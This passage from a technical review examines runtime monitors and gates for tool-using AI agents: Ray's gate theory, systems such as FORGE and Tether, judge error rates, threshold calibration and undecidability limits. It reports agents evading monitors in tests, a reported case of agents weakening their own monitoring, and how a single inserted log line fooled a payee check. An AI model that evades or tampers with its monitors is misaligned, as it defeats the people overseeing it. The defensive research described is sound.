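3. The same argument applies at every later step. The gate therefore lets out the whole trace, which breaks the policy.

Ray also proves that the gate cannot enforce any additional policies by replacing calls or by making random decisions.

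The result resembles Schneider's theorem for halting monitors, but a gate can block one call and let the agent continue. After the gate blocks a wrongful refusal, the adviser can still serve the next customer. In Ray's model, the gate can block every event, so the result does not cover deadlines, which can expire without any call.

### A transfer cap and a revocation rule

Ray's main example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. One rule limits the total that any recipient can receive in a day. The gate keeps a counter for each combination of recipient and day, and blocks a transfer of amount v if

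amount already sent + v > cap.

With a cap of $1,000, it works like this:

| Proposed transfer | Already sent | Decision | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 to Bob, Monday | $0 | allow | $600 |
| $700 to Carol, Monday | $0 | allow | $700 |
| $500 to Bob, Monday | $600 | block | $600 |
| $400 to Bob, Monday | $600 | allow | $1,000 |
| $500 to Bob, Tuesday | $0 | allow | $500 |

Tuesday's transfers use new counters, so nobody has to reset the old ones at midnight. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that dated its own transfers could spread a large sum over several false dates. The gate also needs a reliable way to identify recipients. If it counts by account number and Bob has two accounts, he can receive $2,000.

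Another rule forbids the assistant to send anything after the user revokes its access. The gate only has to store whether the user has revoked it. The rule is nearly the same as Schneider's "no Send after FileRead", except that the assistant can go on doing other work. The gate cannot retrieve an email sent a second before the revocation.

### Payments that someone must confirm later

An edit automaton can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" by holding back each payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray's gate cannot do this, because it has to decide on the payment when the agent proposes it. A payment followed by a confirmation complies with the rule, so a transparent gate must allow the payment. But if the agent never confirms it, the money has gone and the run breaks the rule.

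If the confirmation is the user's approval, the bank can require it before the payment. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and the gate can enforce it. This does not work if the confirmation is a receipt from the payee, which can only come after the payment. If the payment were held back, the receipt would never arrive.

### Checking a rule set before anyone uses it

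Someone writing a rule set may want to know whether the rules can ever block anything. For example, a mistyped field name could produce a transfer cap that never applies. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this question for every rule set if rules may use two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero.

Two such counters can simulate any computer program. A rule can therefore block a call only if a simulated program halts, and no algorithm can predict in general whether a program will halt. A gate could still enforce this rule by running the simulation one step at a time as calls arrive.

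The question becomes answerable under some restrictions. Counters may only increase, and rules may compare them only with fixed numbers, not with each other. A call that names one recipient may affect only that recipient's counters, although a fixed number of overall quotas is also possible. Separate parts of the rule set may not read each other's memory. These restrictions allow two simplifications:

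- Once a total passes its cap, the exact amount no longer matters. For a cap of $1,000, the analysis needs only the whole-dollar values from 0 to 1,000 and one value for "more".
- Recipients do not affect each other, so if any recipient's total can exceed the cap, a run with a single recipient can show it.

An algorithm can then search the remaining cases using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rule set, though the search may take a long time. The restrictions permit the transfer cap, the revocation rule, rate limits and rules that require users to log in before accessing data. They exclude a budget that refunds can replenish, because its counter can go down.

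### Four systems and what they record

Practical systems differ in how much of a run they record, and a rule cannot refer to anything outside that record.

The simplest rules depend mainly on the pending call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. A rule could be triggered by any transfer, check whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, ask the user to confirm. The agent could then pay the son immediately, but would need confirmation to pay a colleague who is also called Bob.

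A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prescribed action, or make a language model re-examine the situation. The last option provides no guarantee, because the model may repeat the mistake. Ray's theorem applies to AgentSpec's rules if software can evaluate the checks exactly, which here requires a correct list of family members.

AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code and all the traffic violations in its tests of automated driving. With rules written by OpenAI's o1 model, it identified 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios.

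Some rules depend on where information came from. An email to an outsider may be harmless if it summarises a public document, but not if the agent has read both a secret file and an untrusted document that could contain malicious instructions. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, records each message, tool call and result in a graph, linked to everything that may have influenced it. Its policies use Datalog, a database query language that can follow these links through chains of any length.

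The graph overestimates influence because FORGE treats everything in the agent's message history as affecting what the agent writes next. A policy against leaks would therefore block a lunch invitation to an outsider once the agent had read both documents.

In another test, several agents shared access to a database of US drug labels. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval for its current session. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. Their conclusions about the drugs were correct in every trial, with or without FORGE.

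*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the order of calls and the objects that connect them. In an example from software for self-driving cars, an agent estimates how a car's camera is moving, then uses the estimate to pick out moving objects in the video. The instructions require it to validate the estimate before using it, but in one recorded run the agent validated only the final output. Every call looked acceptable by itself, but VIGIL can detect that no earlier call validated the estimate and block the step that uses it.

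VIGIL can also express rules that require a later action, but it checks them only when the run ends. By then the call that created the obligation has already taken effect, so VIGIL can detect a violation but not prevent it. In 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

VIGIL uses a language model to translate written instructions into rules, and a solver then checks the rules exactly. The solver cannot correct a rule whose meaning differs from the instruction. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

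A tool call such as "run this script" does not show which files the script will read or where it will send them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its system calls, and makes the file changes permanent only if the policy allows them. This restores some of the edit automaton's power to hold actions back. Tether also holds each network request, but it has to decide whether to allow it while the script waits for a reply.

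Suppose an agent runs three commands:

1. Upload a status report to an outside website.
2. Copy a confidential inventory over the report.
3. Upload the report again.

The first and third commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the third. When the agent copies the inventory, Tether transfers the label "sensitive" to the report.

Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language for programs and computer-checked proofs. For one 24-rule policy, Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees that hold for sequences of actions of any length. One is that an agent that starts without secret data never receives any. The proofs are about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", and do not show that Tether correctly translates a script's behaviour into those actions. To test the translation, they generated file operations at random and instructed an agent to evade the monitor.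 The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps it found.

Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, but also 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. A language-model monitor with the same policy in its instructions caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues had refined their policy using benchmark runs, so Tether may make more errors on unfamiliar tasks. Some false alarms occurred because a command searched the whole disk and opened secret files along the way. Tether then treated the agent as having read those files and blocked what it did next.

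| System | What it records | A rule it can express | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The pending action and selected events | Ask the user before a transfer outside the family | Events that nobody has defined as triggers |
| FORGE | Messages, calls and results, with possible influences | Send nothing outside if it depends on both secret and untrusted data | Network traffic that bypasses the software libraries it watches |
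| VIGIL | Calls in order, with arguments and outputs | Use an estimate only after validating that same estimate | Calculations inside a script |
| Tether | File and network activity, with sensitivity labels | Upload a file only if none of its content came from a sensitive one | Malicious code in a file the agent may edit |

Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether cannot enforce liveness properties or precisely guarantee hyperproperties such as noninterference. The phrase "none of its content" in the table describes a stricter substitute for noninterference, because Tether treats any script that reads one file and then writes another as having passed information between them.

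### When blocking helps the agent finish its task

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that four simple checks made an agent more successful on a benchmark of airline booking tasks, although a monitor might be expected to make an agent safer but less useful. The booking software executes any well-formed call, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures observed with the model gpt-4o-mini, the agent left the bookings in a wrong state and no error message appeared.

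One check determines whether a booking can be cancelled, based on the fare, timing, insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. When a check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The four checks together raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

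Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so each rule is worth measuring separately, even when software can evaluate all of them exactly. The checks added little in a retail benchmark, where the tools themselves reject forbidden calls. With the stronger model GPT-5.2, success on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that experiment only once. Palumbo and colleagues found a smaller average gain on airline tasks from the same benchmark, from 74.7% to 81.5%, across three models including GPT-5.2.

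If one of Reddy and colleagues' checks crashes, the agent's call goes ahead. This avoids blocking legitimate calls because of a programming error, but the guarantee then holds only while the checks work. A bank should probably not copy this feature, since a monitor that blocks the call after a crash would remain sound.

Enforcement can also make an agent much less useful. On AgentDojo, one of FORGE's policies reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed when it wasn't under attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy lowered these shares to 0.6% and 33.2%. These policies blocked some calls that the tasks needed, whereas the airline checks mostly blocked calls that would have ruined the task anyway.

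In customer-service tasks studied by Dantas and colleagues, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey rates this evidence as weak because it comes from a single study. Still, blocking an action does not give the agent a better one, and an incomplete set of rules leaves other routes open.

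### What a recorded run has to contain

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five general rules by replaying recorded runs through an existing monitor. One rule forbids payments without an earlier approval. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

The false alarms came mainly from the benchmark's design. Each AgentDojo run contains only one message from the user, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve a specific payment. A rule against unapproved payments therefore flags every payment. By contrast, users in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, can reply to the agent's proposals. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of its recorded runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

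A rule about the payee's history distinguished attacks from ordinary payments better. An agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and then send money either to a supplier who appears in those transactions or to an account that appears only in a malicious email. A monitor needs the results of the earlier calls to tell these payments apart. When Kekatos and colleagues flagged only payments to unfamiliar payees, false alarms in the banking tasks fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%.

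This rule depends on a record that attackers can partly write themselves. Kekatos and colleagues edited each flagged run by adding one line that presented the attacker's account as a known payee. This removed 94% of the monitor's banking alarms. They then changed the monitor to accept a payee only if the name came from the reply to a lookup that the agent had actually made. After this change, the added lines had no effect, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who controlled the lookup service could still evade the monitor.

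Without the added lines, the weak and corrected rules gave identical results, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness. The three attack datasets lacked the information needed to test other rules. None recorded the time of each event, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test a rule that consent expires after 24 hours. They recommend recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data, any approval, and the system's state before and after.

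### Agents that can reach their monitor

Schneider assumed that a program cannot tamper with its monitor. This is harder to ensure when the program is an agent that edits files, stops processes and changes settings as part of its normal work. Sistla and colleagues assume that an attacker may know Tether's policy but cannot change the policy or the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee does not cover any policy that lets the agent change the monitor or its rules.

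A monitor can provide some of this protection itself. "The agent never changes the monitor's files" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it like any other rule about files. But the gate can block only changes made through the routes it checks. An unchecked route to the monitor's settings is more serious than one to the email server, because it could defeat every rule and not just those about email.

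In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

A bank can reduce this risk by running the monitor under a separate account that the agent has no permission to use. The guarantee then depends on the operating system's access controls, and on nobody giving the agent that permission later.

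## Norms whose terms need a fallible judge

Suppose the bank's agent also writes emails to surveyors, solicitors and estate agents. One of Ray's example rules, never to email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list, would suit it. This is a safety property, because nobody can take back an email that breaks it. Software can check the recipient against the list exactly, but it also has to determine whether the text contains personal data. A search for account numbers would not catch "the couple at number 12 are divorcing, so please hurry with the valuation". The monitor therefore needs a judge, which can make mistakes. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) reports that, in tests on tables of data, most language models classified generic ID numbers as harmless, whereas their errors on humanitarian data were mainly false alarms.

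With a fallible judge, a gate can guarantee in every run only that no email the judge flags reaches an unapproved recipient. Any guarantee about personal data itself has to be probabilistic. The gate could enforce the rule in every run only if the judge were perfect.

The probability that a violation gets past the judge can be far from zero. Cai, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, tested an email agent whose drafts a language model checked before they were sent. Private details still leaked in 11.4% of 149 ordinary tasks, and in 28.2% when the requests pressed for such details. The same language model, with different instructions, counted the leaks, so these figures are also estimates by a fallible judge.

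### Misses and false blocks

A miss occurs when the gate allows an action that breaks the rule, and a false block when it stops an action that complies. Their rates are

miss rate β = P(allow | violation)

false-block rate α = P(block | compliant).

A judge typically gives each email a score, and the gate blocks emails that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

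Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the rates of false blocks and missed violations for a judge that checks a coding agent's actions. The judge's quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A slower second stage re-examines only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can correct false blocks but can also let through violations that the first stage caught. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

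Asking a person to approve every action is not necessarily safer than using an automated judge. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their routine approval requests. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the automated judge blocked 89%. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but they also became less attentive as they handled more requests, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

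For any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between the two kinds of error. Suppose the bank's judge gives only three scores:

| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of harmless emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 2% | 40 |
| Medium | 19% | 28% | 0.68 |
| Low | 1% | 70% | 0.014 |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 20% of violations and blocks 2% of harmless emails. If it also blocks emails with medium scores, it misses 1% of violations and blocks 30% of harmless emails. To miss exactly 10% of violations, it can block every email with a high score and a random 53% of those with medium scores, in which case it blocks about 17% of harmless emails.

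No other rule based on these scores can miss 10% with fewer false blocks. The ratio measures how much the gate reduces misses for each percentage point of false blocks, so the gate should block the emails with the highest ratio first and stop when misses fall to 10%. Any other rule with the same miss rate would allow some emails with a higher ratio and block others with a lower one, which causes more false blocks. Statisticians call this result the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Ray applies it to gates and notes that combining several judges cannot beat the limit if they all use the same information.

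More information can improve the trade-off. Ray constructed 123 pairs of agent actions. Within each pair, the action and the instruction were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted text that the agent had read. A judge that sees only the action cannot distinguish the two, so it can rank them correctly only half the time. When the judges also received the source of the instruction, one with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised action as riskier in 97% of pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 56%, counting ties as half.

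The Neyman–Pearson limit applies to gates that can only allow or block. Cai and colleagues added a small local model that rewrote each draft before the check, replacing private details with more general statements. Leaks in ordinary tasks fell from 11.4% to 4.0%, and the share of usable emails rose from 85% to 93%.

### How errors build up

A small miss rate can still produce a large risk over a long run. If a run contains H violating steps and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

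1 − (1 − β)^H.

If the judge misses 1% of violations, the chance that it misses at least one in 100 violating steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.05%. But most agents do not attempt a violation at every step. If each step has a 2% chance of being a violation and the miss rate is 1%, the chance of a miss over 100 steps is about 2%.

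A judge's errors are often not independent, because a judge that misses one veiled reference to an illness may also miss the next. In the extreme case, a judge with a 1% miss rate either misses all 100 violations in a run or catches them all. The chance of at least one leak is then 1%, compared with 63% if the errors were independent, but the expected number of leaks is one in both cases.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, found a similar concentration in the behaviour of agents. They tested 12 agents on 936 tasks, and the agents leaked private data in 32.5% to 94.4% of single runs. Repeating each task five times raised these rates by only 4 to 19 percentage points. If every task had the same chance of a leak and the runs were independent, five attempts would have raised the lowest rate to 86%. The smaller increase suggests that the agents leaked data nearly every time on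 some tasks and rarely on others.

### Calibrating the threshold

The bank does not know its judge's miss rate, but it can choose a threshold that limits the rate without knowing how the scores are distributed. The method, which Ray takes from earlier work on conformal risk control, has three steps:

1. Collect n emails that people have labelled as violations, and have the judge score them.
2. Choose a target miss rate δ, and round (n + 1)δ down to a whole number k.
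3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is zero, block everything.

With 39 labelled violations and a target of 10%, k is 4. The next violating email that the agent writes brings the total to 40. If each of the 40 is equally likely to have any rank, the new one has a 4 in 40 chance of being among the four lowest. The gate misses it only in that case, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

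The limit on misses holds even if the judge is poor. A poor judge gives some violations very low scores, which lowers the threshold and increases false blocks. The theorem also covers outcomes other than hit or miss. *CARE* (2026), which applies it to medical summaries, states it for any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the setting becomes stricter. A bank could therefore count a leaked diagnosis as a greater loss than a leaked first name and limit the average loss.

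The certificate assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled violations and the next one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. A random sample of the agent's own violations could satisfy this. Old emails by bank employees might not, because the agent may reveal personal data in different ways than they did. Anthropic's two-stage judge missed 17% of the real unauthorised actions but 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to exfiltrate data, so a certificate based on the artificial cases would not cover the real ones.

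Ray shows that a certificate calibrated on ordinary cases weakens when somebody chooses inputs to mislead the judge. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that no filter can reliably identify every forbidden text by its meaning, under certain assumptions about what models and their users can do.

Even without an adversary, the method may have too few examples. For a target of 5%, k is zero unless the bank has at least 19 labelled violations. With fewer, the gate meets the target by blocking every email. A whole run requires many more. The simplest way to limit the risk to 5% over 100 emails is to allow each one a miss rate of 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 labelled violations. The bank can instead calibrate on complete runs, counting a run as a failure if the gate would allow any violation in it. This avoids dividing the target by 100, but the recorded runs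 must then be exchangeable with future ones.

The certificate also limits only the average failure rate, so the rate may exceed the target for some calibration sets the bank might collect, or for some kinds of violation. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied gates that check each field of a tool call for malicious influence. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as an email's recipient, made up about 12% of all fields in one set of tests. A limit of 1% on the average failure rate therefore allows a rate of up to 1%/0.12, or about 8%, in those fields. In another benchmark, a gate with a limit of 10% had an average failure rate of 2.9%, yet it allowed every such field that an attacker had altered.

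Rahman and colleagues solve this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of field. But a 1% limit requires at least 99 examples of that kind, and their calibration sets never contained more than 22 fields holding credentials such as passwords. They had to pool rare kinds of field, so the certificate does not cover credentials separately.

### The cost of a strict gate

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray calibrated each gate on half the instructions and tested it on the other half, over 500 random splits. A 5% target requires at least 19 attackers' goals for calibration, and half of 35 is fewer than that, so every gate blocked everything at that target.

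With a 10% target, the threshold was the lowest score that the judge gave to any attacker's goal in the calibration half. One judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. These judges received only a line of instruction, without the agent's actions or their context. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, another judge with the same 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of harmless calls. The share of harmless cases blocked to obtain a certificate therefore depends heavily on the judge and the cases.

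Ray also ran a live agent through 949 episodes without a gate and with each of two gates. Both gates used fixed, uncalibrated thresholds, so they had no certificate.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Stricter | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The lighter gate's effect on attacks could be due to chance. The stricter gate clearly prevented attacks, but it also blocked 85% of the calls in 560 office-task episodes where no attack succeeded with or without it. Task success in those episodes fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The agent was a small model that failed most tasks even without a gate, so the drop might be larger or smaller for a stronger agent.

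### What an agent does after a block

Ray repeated part of the live experiment and compared 389 matched pairs of episodes, each with one episode run under the stricter gate and one without it. In 34 pairs the attack succeeded only without the gate. In 5 it succeeded only with the gate, because blocking one action had led the agent to a different one that served the attacker.

A log from an agent without a gate contains no information about such reactions. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems, adapted here to the bank. Two agents each write two emails per run, and the judge gives every email the same score. The first email breaks the rule half the time. If the first email goes out, the second is always harmless, so without a gate the two agents produce the same kinds of log.

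After a block, however, the first agent always writes a harmless email, while the second breaks the rule again half the time. A gate that must never miss a violation has to block the first email from either agent. It can then allow the first agent's second email, but it must block the second agent's. On average, it wrongly blocks half an email per run for the first agent and one for the second. The bank could not find this difference by analyzing the original logs and would have to run the same tasks with the gate on.

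The same problem affects calibration, because emails that an agent writes after a block may not be exchangeable with any in the logs. If the bank knows how its agent reacts to a block, it can design the gate accordingly. In a small model that Ray calculated exactly, retries with the same score were violations 60% of the time if the blocked proposal had a high score, but 2% of the time if it had a low one. To keep the risk of a violation at 5%, a gate that took the blocked proposal's score into account had to make an average of 0.55 false blocks per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

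Many agents perform poorly after a monitor blocks them. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the source Dantas and colleagues cite for the finding that customer-service agents rarely finish tasks safely under a monitor. After at least one block, the agents completed 21% of tasks in the best case and almost none in complex retail cases. The monitor was also unsound, because it accepted an agent's latest proposal by default after three rejections in the same turn. This default may explain some of the unsafe completions, rather than agents finding ways around the monitor.

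In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate a computer had little effect. It turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it, so the share of tasks completed safely stayed at 62.2%.

### Judges and exact checks

A judge can give consistent answers that are wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 customer-service episodes, then used a language model to judge whether the agent had handled each one correctly. When the model judged the same episode twice, its verdicts agreed 98.2% of the time, but they matched the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time.

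Im compared the judges with a simple exact check of whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change occurred. Two people had labelled 120 of the episodes. In 11 of these the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy, and 55 were correct in every respect.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
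|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 40 |
| Exact check | 11 | 2 |

When the stronger judge was given the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also rejected most of the correct episodes. The exact check also caught every forbidden change and rejected only 2 correct episodes, but someone has to specify in advance whether each task calls for a change. It also missed 25 episodes in which the agent should have made a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. A similar check on the bank's emails could catch a message to a surveyor when the agent should have sent none, but it could not detect that a message the agent was supposed to send mentioned a customer's divorce.

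Im also tested gates that used a language model to check each change before it happened. The gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, and in two episodes that Im traced, they rejected legitimate changes because the model lacked information. The model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the gate repeatedly treated the status as unconfirmed.

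Even the two human annotators initially agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 65% of episodes, and in 74% after discussing their criteria. None of the four main evaluators matched the final labels on this question more often than a rule that labels every episode "compliant". A bank that calibrates a gate needs people to label violations, and they may disagree about what counts as personal data. The certificate then limits how often the gate misses what those people would have labelled a violation.

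## What inputs and outputs cannot show about the system

A monitor can block every wrongful refusal under the 30% rule even if nobody knows whether the mortgage adviser would ever attempt one. To certify the adviser, the bank would have to establish before running it that it will never attempt one. Hamlen and colleagues note that, for arbitrary programs, ruling out a prohibited event in advance is equivalent to the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve that problem in general.

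Where possible, certifying a program before it runs avoids slowing it down and finds faults before they do any harm. A monitor may find a fault halfway through a task. If an agent has already paid a surveyor, blocking its next payment does not recover the surveyor's fee.

### Programs that misbehave only if a search succeeds

Suppose the bank's agent writes small programs to process applications, and a gatekeeper decides whether each program may run. Pérez-Acle proved limits on what such a gatekeeper can establish, even if it can read the code and test the program for as long as it likes. The theorem covers three requirements:

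- the program never performs a forbidden action, such as sending money outside the bank;
- its public output is the same for both possible values of a secret;
- it eventually answers every input.

A procedure confirms a category of programs if it eventually returns "yes" for every program in the category and never for any other program. It may run forever on the others.

| Requirement | Can a procedure confirm all violations? | Can a procedure confirm all compliant programs? |
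|---|---|---|
| No forbidden action | yes | no |
| Output independent of the secret | no | no |
| An answer to every input | no | no |

The theorem rules out a procedure that confirms every program in the category, but a gatekeeper can still confirm many individual programs. For example, a program with no instruction for sending money never sends any.

The gatekeeper can confirm that a program performs a forbidden action by running it and waiting. Confirming that a program never performs one is harder. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians had found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote, so nobody could certify the program.

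A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle the matter for this program, but not for every program of this kind:

1. Suppose a procedure could confirm every program that never sends money outside the bank.
2. Take any search, and write a program that runs the search and sends money only if it succeeds. The program is safe exactly when the search never succeeds.
3. Apply the procedure to this program while running the search separately. Either the search eventually succeeds or the procedure eventually confirms that the program is safe.
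4. This would reveal, for any search, whether it ever succeeds. That would solve the halting problem, so the procedure cannot exist.

A monitor can let the program search for as long as the bank allows and block the transfer if the program attempts one, so enforcement doesn't require predicting how the search will end.

Some confidentiality violations are easy to confirm. If two runs with different secrets publish different numbers in the same position, the output depends on the secret. But suppose a program publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, and publishes 0 only after a search succeeds if the secret is 1. Pérez-Acle's definition ignores timing, so the program complies if the search ever succeeds. If it never does, one run publishes a 0 and the other publishes nothing, which is a violation. To confirm the violation, the gatekeeper would have to establish that the search will never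 succeed. Compliance is no easier to confirm, because another program could publish the secret if a search succeeds, and would comply only if the search never did.

The same construction applies to the requirement to answer every customer. A program that must finish a search before answering anyone breaks the requirement exactly when the search never succeeds. Another program could run the search for n steps when customer n applies, and answer only if the search has not yet succeeded. This program answers everyone exactly when the search never succeeds, so even a million answered customers would not show that the next one will get an answer.

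### Why reading the code does not help

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper already has the code of the Goldbach program, which is short and easy to read. The difficulty comes from the mathematical question on which the program's behaviour depends, not from a lack of information about the program.

Better analysis tools can certify more programs, but each reliable tool fails to certify some safe program of about its own length. Pérez-Acle constructs such a program, which searches for a certificate of its own safety issued by the tool and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Certifying the program would make it unsafe, so a reliable tool never does. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. A person who follows this argument could add the program to the tool's approved list, but the extended tool would then miss another program constructed in the same way.

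A gatekeeper can confirm requirements that a program meets by visibly doing something within a finite time. For example, it can confirm that a program calls the bank's audit service on a particular test input by running the program on that input until it makes the call. A program can't meet a requirement to never do something, or to do something for every customer, in this way.

### Time limits and approved lists

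A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, provided that the requirement to answer everyone covers only a fixed number of inputs. If the bank stops every program after an hour, the gatekeeper can check whether a program would send money in that time by running it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect.

If programs can simulate each other efficiently, a checker that is always right must run for a time roughly proportional to the time limit on some programs. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing otherwise, so any verdict that arrives with enough time left for the program to act is wrong.

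Real computers have finite memory, which also makes the questions decidable in principle. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it has not acted after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never act. For only 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ steps, too many to run in practice.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the problem by building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned and requiring every run to end. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that such a guarantee covers one fixed system, and that no algorithm can determine in general whether it will still hold after a system modifies itself. This objection matters little for an adviser that stays the same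 between releases, although the bank would need a new certificate after each retraining. The bank could keep the same monitor for the 30% rule, because the rule refers only to applications and decisions.

The gatekeeper also does not have to classify every program. Let O be the programs it must allow, P all the compliant programs, and A the programs it actually allows. It needs

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can achieve this exactly when some set A between O and P is decidable. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, A need only be confirmable. For example, the bank might need only programs that read an application and calculate the monthly payment with a fixed formula. It can recognise these from their text and refuse all others. The Linux kernel's verifier for extensions similarly admits only programs that it can prove safe.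 But if the bank must allow every safe program, no suitable set exists.

A simple list of forbidden actions can exclude many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of a program with three, four or five states and allowed only those that contained no forbidden action, even in parts that would never run. This rule allowed 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

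To find out how often ordinary programs cause problems, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of these showed unsafe behavior early. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length.

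Longer confidentiality tests still wrongly rejected some compliant programs. For tests of at least 64 steps, the share of compliant programs rejected stayed between 0.03% and 0.37%, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle traced the errors in the longest tests to programs that published the same endless sequence at different speeds depending on which of two secrets they were given, so one sequence was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

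The results were very different when Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers, each against programs written to defeat it, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was right. The other seven, including one that ran programs for half the time, were wrong at every limit. An agent's programs are not random, and not necessarily written to defeat a gatekeeper, so neither experiment gives the error rate a bank should expect.

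### Different dispositions, the same test results

The mortgage adviser might be a fixed neural network that reads one form and always produces a decision. The bank could then in principle check every possible application, but there are too many, so it tests a sample. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examines what such tests can establish about a system's underlying disposition, meaning how it would behave in every situation.

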